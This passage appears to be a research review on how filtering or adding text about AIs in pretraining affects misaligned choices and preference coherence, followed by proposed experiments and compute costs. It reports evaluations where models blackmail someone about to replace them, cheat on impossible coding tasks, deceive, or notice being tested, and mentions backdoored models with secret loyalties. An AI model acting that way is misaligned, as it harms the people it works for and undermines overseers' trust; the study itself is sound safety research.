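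Adding documents late in training had a larger effect on the base models than spreading ten times as many over the whole of training. In a filtering experiment, the same amount of text that gets past the filter could therefore do more damage in midtraining than in pretraining. The midtraining data is also much smaller, so experimenters can filter it more carefully.

In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction in midtraining, and neither worked nearly as well as the targeted documents. One set consisted of public-domain books rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other consisted of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. The stories may have contained too much plot and scenery, or the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. The results on held-out questions are only partial evidence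 against the second explanation. Those questions came from a different source, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes.

### How far to trust the filtering result

Each arm was a single training run, so the published margins of error, about one or two points, cover variation in the rate between prompts but not between training runs. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable from one run to the next, but they can't explain why the model that had read misaligned documents throughout pretraining became substantially less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the proportion of those documents stayed the same.

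The models trained on aligned documents provide a partial check. Filtering helped in two of the three comparisons, though the gaps were small. When the documents were added throughout training, the model trained on the filtered corpus chose the misaligned action 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. When the documents were added only in midtraining, the rates were 2% and 6%. When they were added after midtraining, the filtered model had the higher rate, 3% compared with 1%.

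Position bias could also explain part of the original gap. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% over the two orders, and the unfiltered model had the largest position bias of any of the base models. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Suppose the two models had the same underlying preferences, and only the unfiltered one had a position bias, always towards the same position. For its rate to rise from 31% to 45%, it would have to ignore the content of about 72% of questions and pick its favoured position about 86% of the time. On most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

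### What post-training did to the differences

All four arms then received the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. Both datasets included safety examples. The table shows the rates on matched questions before and after post-training. The rates in the last two columns were measured with a system prompt, an instruction that developers place before a conversation.

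| Arm | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | Told it is an AI assistant | Told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 12% | 9% |

Without a system prompt, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4. With a prompt saying they were AI assistants, the gap was 10 points, because that prompt made the unfiltered model choose more misaligned actions and barely affected the filtered one. This fits the hypothesis, since a model trained on a lot of text about AIs should be affected most by being told it is one.

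The results for the model trained with added misaligned documents don't fit this explanation well. The same prompt made no difference to that model, and after post-training it chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues point to other research in which early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. That could be right, but it must also explain why models that saw the misaligned documents only late in training still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

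The aligned arm became slightly worse, rising from 9% to 13%. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Safety training on those behaviors might have reduced the differences between arms further.

All the rates stayed close to their values after post-training when the models were trained on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. An earlier draft of the study reported that the unfiltered model drifted back to its old rate after less training of this kind, so the result may depend on the setup.

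### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested some of the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. OpenAI then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

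On the two-option questions from the original study, the model trained on text about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. But all three models behaved much better than the smaller models had, and they differed less from one another, especially on the held-out questions.

The models did not rank in the same order on seven more realistic tests of conversation. One test used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents had similar scores on five of the seven. The first behaved better on the blackmail test, and the second behaved better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on every test.

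The researchers also gave the models tasks to carry out as agents, including coding problems that were impossible to solve without cheating. Each kind of document helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the averages did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making AI alignment more prominent to the models, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The models might then recognise misbehaviour more easily, and so learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Alternatively, reading about AI safety may have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested. OpenAI ran no experiment to distinguish these explanations. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training.

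### Why the two studies disagree

| | 6.9-billion-weight models | o4-mini-sized models |
|---|---|---|
| Arm without AI text | Yes | No |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Other text mixed with it | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and DPO, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
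| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, conversations and agent tasks |

All three models in the second study had already been trained on an unfiltered corpus, including whatever it contained about AI, so the results don't directly show whether removing that text changes a model. They show that adding a modest number of documents had little lasting effect on a capable model outside situations like those in the documents.

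It is hard to say which difference in design mattered most. Reasoning is a plausible candidate, because a capable model can easily work out which answer its developers would want. Tice and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action on their questions less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model that answers immediately may rely more on what the AIs in its training text usually do.

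Reinforcement learning is another candidate. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model for blackmail. According to the team that trained them, before post-training the model trained on constitutional documents during midtraining never blackmailed anyone, while its control did so 19% of the time. The rates rose to 31.5% for the model and 37% for its control after supervised fine-tuning, then to 32.5% and 45% after reinforcement learning. With 400 samples per model, the gap after fine-tuning could be chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning is probably real. Post-training clearly undid much of the benefit. OpenAI also found a benefit from aligned documents on its blackmail test.

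### What an average rate can hide

Both studies measured preference content, not coherence. It would be easy to read a rate near 50% as a sign that the model has no real preferences, but very different models can produce the same average:

| Invented model | Misaligned choices | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Leans slightly towards the aligned action on every question | 45% | 0.10 |
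| Always picks the misaligned action on 45% of questions and always the aligned one on the rest | 45% | 1 |
| Always picks the first option on 90% of questions and the aligned action on the rest | 45% | 0.10 |

The strength of preference here works like decisiveness, but it uses only the two options in each question. If p is the probability of choosing the misaligned action on a question, the strength is |2p − 1|, and its average over all questions can't be lower than the strength calculated from the average rate:

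$$\overline{|2p-1|} \;\geq\; |2\bar{p}-1|$$

The model trained with aligned documents had a rate of 9%, which means that the average strength of its preferences was at least 0.82. The minimum is 0.38 for the filtered model, which had a rate of 31%, and 0.10 for the unfiltered model, which had a rate of 45%. The unfiltered model's preferences could still have been as strong as the filtered model's if they favoured different sides on different questions, so these minimums don't show that filtering made the preferences stronger.

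In personality tests, Tice and colleagues asked the base models to answer as an AI system on questions measuring traits such as narcissism and agreeableness. The filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI should behave. If so, text about AI may give a model a more definite character when it answers as an AI, and filtering out that text would weaken the model's preferences as well as change them. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models.

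Even complete answers to the 4,174 questions couldn't reveal a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because each question compares two actions that appear nowhere else in the test. Any set of firm answers would therefore fit some ranking. Measuring coherence requires comparing the same outcomes with one another in many different pairs.

### Re-scoring the released models

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone with modest computing resources could measure how coherent the models' preferences are without pretraining anything. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. *your model organisms might be fried*, from a team at Arcadia, has public code for measuring decisiveness that could serve as a starting point.

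The simplest step would be to ask the original questions again and record the probabilities of both letters. As Buchanan and Foster note, an indifferent model with no position bias gives each letter half the probability. A model with firm but mixed preferences gives nearly all of the probability to one action, and still favors that action when the two swap places. The results would show whether the 45% reflects indifference or firm but mixed preferences. This would take 33,392 prompts per model, as many as the original test.

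Experimenters could count cycles by comparing every pair of 60 outcomes. Half could come from Mazeika and colleagues' list, which includes kayaks and horses, and half could concern AI systems, such as shutdown, oversight and copying a model's weights. The 60 outcomes form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Testing each pair with four wordings in both orders would take 14,160 prompts per model, less than half as many as the original test.

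Researchers should ask each question with and without a statement that the model is an AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment depends on the model identifying as an AI. If AI text also makes preferences coherent in this way, filtering it out should lower coherence mainly when the statement is present. A similar fall without the statement would suggest a broader effect, such as lost capability, which factual comparisons would help to check for.

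These base models are unusually well suited to such a test because their midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and they had fairly little position bias on most prompts. By contrast, the base models that Liu and colleagues tested picked the first option almost every time.

Researchers still need to check each arm for remaining position bias. Wang and colleagues found that models with strong position biases were also more likely to have cycles in their preferences. When they left those models out, the link between capability and coherence weakened somewhat on one set of tasks and was no longer statistically detectable on another. If the unfiltered model has more cycles than the filtered one, a larger position bias might be the reason.

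To allow for cycles that arise by chance, experimenters could adapt Chawla and colleagues' noise comparison. They would simulate noisy answers from each arm's fitted ranking and count only the cycles in excess of the number the simulation produces.

The collection also contains models trained on both the filtered corpus and aligned documents. Comparing them with the model trained on the filtered corpus alone would show whether text about AI can make preferences more coherent in a model otherwise trained on little of it. But the same kind of action is recommended throughout the aligned documents, so a model could make more consistent choices about shutdown and oversight just by learning one rule. If the model also ranked things unrelated to AI, such as kayaks and horses, more consistently, the documents would have had a more general effect.

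Re-scoring the assistants from Tice and colleagues would test only the effect of text about AI, since every arm was trained on the same kinds of human reviews, advice and arguments. The scores might also be too low to compare. The Arcadia team found that decisiveness fell less in weaker models, which were less decisive to begin with. The assistants from Tice and colleagues have half as many weights as the low-scoring one that Nutter and colleagues built, but were post-trained on about ten times as many examples, so their scores are hard to predict.

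With one run per arm, a small effect of filtering would be hard to distinguish from chance. Tice and colleagues saved checkpoints about every 8 billion tokens during midtraining, and scoring several of them would show how much coherence drifts within a single run. This drift is probably smaller than the variation between separate runs, so a difference between the filtered and unfiltered arms should be several times larger than the drift before anyone relies on it.

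## Telling lost preferences from lost capability

Filtering pretraining data could make a model's preferences less coherent even if the removed text had taught the model nothing about what to prefer. Removing text may make a model less capable, and more capable models tend to have more coherent preferences. So even a large drop in coherence that chance can't explain doesn't by itself show that models learn coherent preferences from the removed text.

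The same confound can hide a real effect. Some of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did slightly better on general tests than the unfiltered one. If a preference filter also made a model more capable, that gain could offset a loss of coherence caused by the missing text.

### How closely coherence follows capability

Wang and colleagues compared the cycle rates of 20 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. They measured cycle rates in the models' task choices, using two sets of tasks. One set had 200 questions to answer, 180 of them from the website Quora, and the other had 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work.

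On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45% of the variation between models. Six alternative measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One was the model's release date, at −0.69, so the correlation may reflect differences between older and newer models other than capability.

Position bias explains part of the correlation. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Because Wang and colleagues randomised the order, choices like that are almost random and often form cycles. When they left out every model that would pick its favoured position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. The rank correlation, which extreme models influence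 less, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues still consider the full results more representative, because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever causes them. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but wrong for a filtering experiment, which is about causes. If the model trained on filtered data has more cycles because it picks the first option more often, that isn't evidence that models learn their preferences from reviews and novels.

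The trend also gives a rough estimate of how much a general loss of ability should affect coherence. The 20 models' index scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points. On the Quora trend, a model that scores one point lower than another should have a log cycle rate about 0.04 standard deviations higher. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained scored an average of one point lower than the unfiltered one on their benchmarks. The index and the benchmarks use different scales, but a loss of that size would probably have little effect on coherence. A narrower loss, which would barely change general benchmark scores, is a more serious concern.

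### Damage that benchmarks miss

Decisiveness can fall sharply in models that still do well on standard exams. The paper *your model organisms might be fried* tested three collections of fine-tuned models published by other researchers. One contains models trained to have a character, such as poetic or loving. Another, AuditBench, contains models trained to have hidden habits, such as secret loyalties. The third contains models trained on narrowly harmful data that made them misbehave more widely. Most of the models still did well on MMLU, but almost all had become much less decisive. They also followed instructions less reliably and were worse at predicting ordinary web text.

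Some of the damage was visible in the models' answers. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before that training. Several models had learned their habits from synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. They mentioned it or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 answers. When the team examined 300 of these answers, 41% of the mentions had no connection to the prompt.

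Other researchers disputed much of this in replies to the note. One of AuditBench's developers said they had trained the Qwen models in a new format with no reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. Another critic argued that assistants don't need to predict web text well, and that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow instructions less exactly. The critic added that MMLU scores fell noticeably only in models of that kind, but accepted that the fall in decisiveness might be real.

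These models lost decisiveness through extra training, whereas a filtered model would never have been trained on the missing text, so the damage might be different. But the result shows that MMLU scores reveal little about decisiveness. Even if the filtered and unfiltered models score equally on general benchmarks, the filtered model could have lost some other ability that coherent choices depend on.

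### Three losses that look alike

Filtering might reduce a model's general ability. The model would then misread questions, confuse the answer options, or always pick the first one, which would make its answers less coherent on every subject.

A model trained on the filtered data might instead lose knowledge of the outcomes. Much of what people write about kayaks is in reviews and buying advice. A model trained on little of this text may know that a kayak is a boat but not that owning one means finding somewhere to store it. Its choices about kayaks might then change with the wording of the question, while its choices about tax policy stay the same.

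The third possibility is that the model loses the concept of preferring. It could describe kayaks and parrots accurately and still treat "Which would you prefer?" as an unfamiliar phrase followed by two descriptions.

Evidence on what happens to a concept when most of the text about it is missing comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They studied toxic language, which developers often filter out of training data. Their first experiment used a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in a space of only four dimensions, so the patterns had to overlap. They defined the entanglement of a pattern as its largest overlap with any other:

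$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The unit vector v gives the direction that represents a pattern inside the model. An entanglement of 0 means the pattern shares its direction with no other pattern, and 1 means it shares it completely. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled. As Li and colleagues added examples, the entanglement fell towards the usual level of about 0.8.

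They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. For each version, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none, though the average gain was only about one percentage point. Some of that gain could have come from training on more text overall, because the model with 4chan text was trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the other on about 20 billion. The model without 4chan text still had a usable representation of toxicity. By analogy, a model trained without preference-laden text would probably still have a concept of preferring, though a less distinct one.

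A blurred concept may also make post-training less effective. Li and colleagues scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100, then used DPO to reduce it. The score fell from 41 to 39 for the model trained without 4chan text, and from 50 to 27 for the one trained with 10% 4chan text. If preferences work the same way, the same post-training could teach a filtered model less about choosing than it teaches an unfiltered one.

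Each kind of loss should produce its own pattern of results, as long as the factual comparisons use things that the filter didn't affect:

| What the filtered model lost | General benchmarks | Factual comparisons | Questions about the outcomes | Predicting a described person's choice | Its own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Worse | Less coherent | Worse | Worse | Less coherent |
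| Knowledge of the outcomes | Little change | No change | Worse | No change | Less coherent for the affected outcomes |
| The concept of preferring | Little change | No change | No change | Worse | Less coherent |
| Only its coherent preferences | No change | No change | No change | No change | Less coherent |

### Random deletion and matched scores

Nobody appears to have used a random-deletion control to study preference coherence. The control's main weakness is that it can't measure the effect of lost knowledge about particular outcomes. If a preference filter removes 60% of all mentions of kayaks and random deletion removes 8%, the two training sets differ in how much they contain about kayaks as well as about choosing.

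Another proposal is to check for this by counting how often each outcome's main words appear in the corpus before and after filtering. Lost knowledge is the likely cause if coherence falls mostly for the outcomes that lost the most mentions, but probably not if it falls just as much for outcomes that lost almost none. The check could fail for outcomes that people describe in many different words.

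Experimenters could also match the arms on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would measure it on new text that has passed the filter, since the filtered arm is bound to do worse on reviews and advice. If the filtered arm's loss were still higher, they could train a full-corpus model on fewer tokens, so that the two losses were equal, and then compare the two models' coherence.

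Loss is an average over every token, though, so it can hide a narrow weakness. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on understanding a choice between two options. If the filtered model gave those tokens a tenth of the probability that the full-corpus model did, its average loss would be only about 0.0002 higher, too little to notice. Benchmark scores can hide a narrow weakness too, as the fine-tuned models showed. Matching the models' losses can also correct too much. Training on text about people's choices may help a model predict many kinds of writing about people. If so, weakening the full-corpus model until the losses matched would remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

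### Testing whether the model understands the question

A more direct check is to test each outcome separately. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders include such a test. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When GLM-4.5 chose between each of these outcomes and saving one alligator from death, its chance of choosing the person's happiness fell at two of the six steps up. Since models rarely misordered the rungs themselves, Ajayi and colleagues conclude that confusion about the order does not explain failures like this.

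Experimenters who filter pretraining data would need to word the test differently. Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between rungs, so a model with no concept of preferring might fail even if it understood every rung. The experimenters could instead ask, "In which case is the person happier?" For outcomes that aren't on a ladder, they could ask a few factual questions, such as whether a parrot is likely to outlive a dog. They would then repeat the main analysis using only the outcomes that the models in every arm understood. Nobody appears to have tried this with filtered models.

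Such questions can miss gaps in a model's knowledge. A model might order the rungs correctly by recognising that "slight" is less than "strong", without having learned much about happiness. It might also have learned what a carbon tax is but not connect it with the price of petrol, and a consistent judgement about the tax could depend on that connection.

The model's understanding of the concept of preferring needs a separate test, which is also a proposal. The experimenters could describe a person and ask for a prediction: "Priya prefers trains to buses. Both would get her there on time. Which does she take?" A model that understands the word can answer without having any preferences of its own. Half of the questions should name the preferred option second ("Priya likes buses less than trains"), so that a model can't pass by repeating the first option. A model could still pass if it has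 learned what the word means for other people but doesn't connect it with a question addressed to itself.

### Factual comparisons scored for cycles

If a filtered model can no longer handle paired questions, it should become less consistent about facts too. To check this, the experimenters can ask "Which is heavier?" about many pairs of objects and count cycles as they do for preferences. Chawla and colleagues have already scored factual and evaluative comparisons in the same way, but only in finished models. Using the factual scores to compare filtered and unfiltered models is a proposal.

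Their results suggest that a model can be consistent about facts and inconsistent about values, or the other way round. A single ordering was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's answers about city populations and isotope half-lives, but its answers to the moral dilemmas took about two. Qwen 2.5 14B's answers took between four and five orderings for the half-lives and about two for the jokes. Needing fewer orderings isn't the same as being more coherent, though, because a single ordering can also describe answers that are mostly noise.

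For the comparison to be fair, the factual questions must be about as hard as the evaluative ones. Almost any model will rank a whale as heavier than a mouse, so easy pairs would hide damage to capability. The experimenters should choose factual items on which the unfiltered arm's answers are about as decisive, and contain about as many cycles, as its answers about the outcomes.

The lists may still differ in length. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) accounts for this by taking random groups of a fixed number of items and measuring how often the choices within a group are free of cycles. Both lists should use groups of the same size, because group size strongly affects the score. A model that chooses at random will avoid a cycle in 75% of groups of three, but in only about 12% of groups of five. Five items form ten pairs, so the choices can come out in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of these fit a ranking.

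The experimenters can then subtract any factual loss from the evaluative one:

$$\text{excess loss} = (E_{\text{control}} - E_{\text{filtered}}) - (F_{\text{control}} - F_{\text{filtered}})$$

E is coherence on evaluative choices and F is coherence on factual ones. The control is the random-deletion arm.

An excess loss could still come from lost ability. Comparing weights involves a single property, whereas choosing between a kayak and a parrot involves cost, enjoyment and years of care. A filtered model that had become worse at combining several considerations would fail the preference test even though it passed the weight test. A better match would be factual questions that also require combining several considerations, such as "Which takes more hours of work over ten years, owning a kayak or owning a parrot?"

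Subtracting the drop in capability from the drop in preference can also hide a real effect. Product reviews are full of factual comparisons, such as which tent is lighter. If models learn from reviews how to rank things in general, removing the reviews would lower both scores, and the subtraction would make the effect of the reviews look smaller than it was.

### Teaching the missing vocabulary back

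If the filtered model has lost only the concept of preferring, brief fine-tuning might restore it. The training data could be a few thousand examples about invented people, each stating what someone prefers and then what that person chooses. Experimenters would test the model's own preferences before and after the fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tried this.

The examples must not teach the model the preferences that the experiment is studying. If they followed one person through many choices, the model could learn that choices should be consistent. Each item should therefore appear in only one example. A cycle needs at least three items that each appear in two comparisons, so these examples can't show whether a person's choices avoid cycles. Half of the invented people should want unpopular things, such as a smaller salary, so that the examples don't show the model what people usually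 like.

Every arm should get the same lesson, because further training can itself lower decisiveness. The experimenters should also check whether phrases from the lesson appear in unrelated answers, as PRISM-4 did. A milder version would put a definition of "prefer" and a few examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

If coherence recovers, the filtered model probably already had most of a ranking but couldn't express it. If it doesn't recover, the ranking may never have formed, or the lesson may have been too short for a model that started with a weak concept of preferring. The test with Priya would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that still fails it after the lesson hasn't learned the word.

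### A worked example

The scores below are invented. The factual and evaluative questions are equally hard for the unfiltered model.

| Measure | Full corpus | Random deletion | No human preference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on general benchmarks | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Correct answers about the outcomes | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Correct predictions of a described person's choice | 94% | 94% | 71% |
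| Factual decisiveness | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Factual cycle rate, majority choices | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Evaluative decisiveness | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Evaluative cycle rate, majority choices | 4% | 4% | 13% |

Compared with random deletion, filtering lowers evaluative decisiveness by 0.22 and factual decisiveness by 0.01, so the excess loss is 0.21. The evaluative cycle rate more than triples, while the factual one doesn't change. The filtered model can still read a paired question, keep track of the options and answer consistently. It also has nearly as much information about the outcomes as the other models.

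The filtered model understands poorly what preferring means, and that alone could make its own answers erratic. It predicts a described person's choice only 71% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Its erratic answers are therefore not enough to show that the missing text taught the unfiltered model its preferences.

Suppose all three models then get the vocabulary lesson. The filtered model's predictions rise to 93%, about the same as the others'. Its evaluative decisiveness rises to 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the random-deletion model, and its evaluative cycle rate falls to 8%. The factual scores don't change, so the excess loss is now 0.09.

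More than half of the original loss therefore disappeared once the model understood the question. If the lesson taught only vocabulary, the best estimate of what the missing text contributed to coherent preferences is 0.09. If the lesson also taught the model something about how to choose, the true figure is higher, possibly as high as 0.21. Repeating the lesson with a tenth as many examples would help narrow the range. If the model's predictions still reached 93% but its decisiveness rose less than before, the longer lesson probably taught it more than vocabulary.

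## Cost, model size and artificial corpora

Pretraining accounts for nearly all the cost of a filtering experiment, because every arm needs several models of its own. Adding a vocabulary lesson or an extra set of test questions costs little.

### How much computing the experiment needs

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, estimate the cost of training with a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

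$$C = 6ND$$

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Training uses two of the six operations to predict the token and the other four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That works out to 316 trillion operations per second per chip, around a third of the H100's theoretical peak. This rate is ordinary for training, so the compute and time figures are consistent.

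Seven arms with three seeds each make 21 runs, which would take 420,000 H100 hours, or two and a half weeks on a cluster of 1,000 chips. The eighth arm, in which a language model rewords passages but keeps their choices, would bring the total to 480,000 hours. Experimenters could avoid one pretraining run by using a released checkpoint as the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues did this with a checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues, so they only had to midtrain it.

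Post-training costs much less than pretraining. The supervised fine-tuning in the same study covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the model had already been trained on, so post-training every base model in two different ways would barely change the budget.

The computing needed for filtering depends on the size of the model that processes the text. A classifier only makes predictions, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes six. A classifier with 100 million parameters could process 500 billion tokens with less than half a percent of the computing used in a training run. A 70-billion-parameter judge would need as much computing as three training runs to process the same text.

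The rule is less reliable for small models. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, the largest with a billion parameters, in about 820,000 H100 hours. At the speed Tice and colleagues achieved, the rule's estimate would be only about 650,000 hours even if every model had been the largest size, and it is lower still because most were far smaller. Small models probably leave much of the chip idle. A budget for pilot runs should therefore be several times the rule's estimate.

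### What it costs in money

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. Nebius, a large provider, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The 21 runs would therefore cost about $1.15 million at the index price, $1.5 million at the median advertised rate and $1.9 million at Nebius's list price.

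Older cost estimates are now too low. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rental prices have risen 35% since January, so a budget set then would now buy about a quarter less computing.

Cost rises steeply with size, because larger models usually also train on more text. The costs in the table are based on the index price and on the chip speed that Tice and colleagues achieved. The rows for 3 billion and 30 billion parameters assume about 80 tokens per parameter, the same ratio they used for their models.

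| Parameters | Tokens | H100 hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 530 | $1,400 | $30,000 |
| 3 billion | 240 billion | 3,800 | $10,000 | $220,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | $55,000 | $1.15 million |
| 30 billion | 2.4 trillion | 380,000 | $1 million | $22 million |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 5.5 million | $15 million | $320 million |

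The last row shows roughly what a developer might spend on a serious open model. One such run costs about 280 times as much as a run by Tice and colleagues, and only a large company or a government could pay for 21 runs at that price.

The proposal to filter out mentions of consciousness estimates that training would cost $3 million to $30 million. Its proposers want to copy Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 is cheaper to train than its size suggests because it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. Applying the rule to those 32 billion parameters and Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens gives about $7 million, well within the proposers' range. They expect to spend another $30,000 on a first version of the filtered data and about $1 million on the full version. All 21 runs of the small preference experiment would cost little more than that $1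 million, so such expensive filtering would make no sense at the small scale.

All these figures leave out salaries and failed runs.

### How much two identical runs differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied what happens when only the seed changes. They took five sizes of an existing model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained nine more copies of each. The copies started from different random weights and read the same documents in a different order. Average accuracy on standard tests hardly varied between copies. Only two of the 50 runs stood out as unusual, both at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked.

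Individual answers varied much more. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the copies question by question, copies of the same model had a chance-corrected agreement score of only about 0.5 out of 1. Some of the disagreement must come from questions where small models are guessing, but it still matters for preferences, because two models trained on identical text could be equally coherent and yet favour different outcomes. If the fitted utilities of the filtered and unfiltered arms correlate at 0.7, and two seeds of the unfiltered arm also correlate at 0.7, there is no evidence that filtering changed which outcomes the model prefers.

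The averages vary in larger models too. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some corpora, the accuracy of billion-parameter models on most tests had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between seeds.

No comparable figure for decisiveness seems to exist. If its standard deviation between seeds were 0.03, the difference between two arms with three seeds each would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. With ten seeds per arm, the margin would be about 0.03. Three seeds would be enough to detect the drop of 0.16 in the invented example above, but not the extra drop of 0.02 from removing neutral subjects instead of random text. It makes sense to give more seeds to the few arms that matter most, such as the arm without human preference text and its control. The experimenters should also decide in advance to rerun any model whose training loss spikes, since one bad run out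 of three can change an arm's average substantially.

### When small runs predict large ones

If small models ranked the arms in the same order as large ones, the large ones would not need to be trained. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for ordinary capabilities. They pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three seeds each, and checked how often results at a small size correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better billion-parameter model. Results from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of the pairs, using roughly a fiftieth of the computing power. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none beat ranking the corpora at one small size.

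An 80% success rate is less impressive for an experiment with only a few arms, because guessing is right 50% of the time. The method also can't predict a crossover, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Trends in the study often crossed, though the researchers say it is hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

How well small models predict the results of large ones depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, very small models could predict the results with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, even the large models did little better than chance, and predictions were useless until the experimenters had used almost as much computing power as the full run would need. Preference coherence could be as hard to predict as BoolQ. If a 150-million-parameter model chooses almost at random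 whatever its corpus contains, filtering will seem to have no effect.

Small runs can be more useful when the measure is continuous. On two programming tests, researchers used small models to predict which corpus was better. Their predictions were no better than chance when they counted correct answers, but were right about 80% of the time when they used the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The same change didn't help with mathematics. The programming results are another reason to read the exact probabilities of the two letters in a preference test instead of counting majority choices.

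The released models also allow a first test that would cost almost nothing. One of the 25 corpora is Dolma, a large open collection, and another is Dolma without text from Reddit, where people often ask for advice, recommend things and explain what they would choose. Anyone could score the models trained on these two corpora for coherence, with three seeds at a billion parameters and no new pretraining. Reddit also contains jokes, news and technical help, so a difference in coherence wouldn't show that preference text was responsible. The models are also all base models and may be too small to handle the questions. The test would still provide the missing estimate of how much coherence varies between seeds.

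### How large a model has to be

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, so a small model's preferences may not be coherent enough for filtering to cause a noticeable drop. People discussing the consciousness proposal face a similar problem and disagree widely about how large the model must be.

- **3 to 8 billion parameters.** Someone already building a version of the experiment has trained models of about 3 billion parameters and plans to finish with 8 billion. The argument is mainly practical: a demonstration at this size would show that the training works and could attract money for a larger one.
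- **About 30 billion.** Another participant expects interesting results here, and suggests choosing the size by naming an ability the model must have, such as noticing that it is being tested, and finding an existing model that has it.
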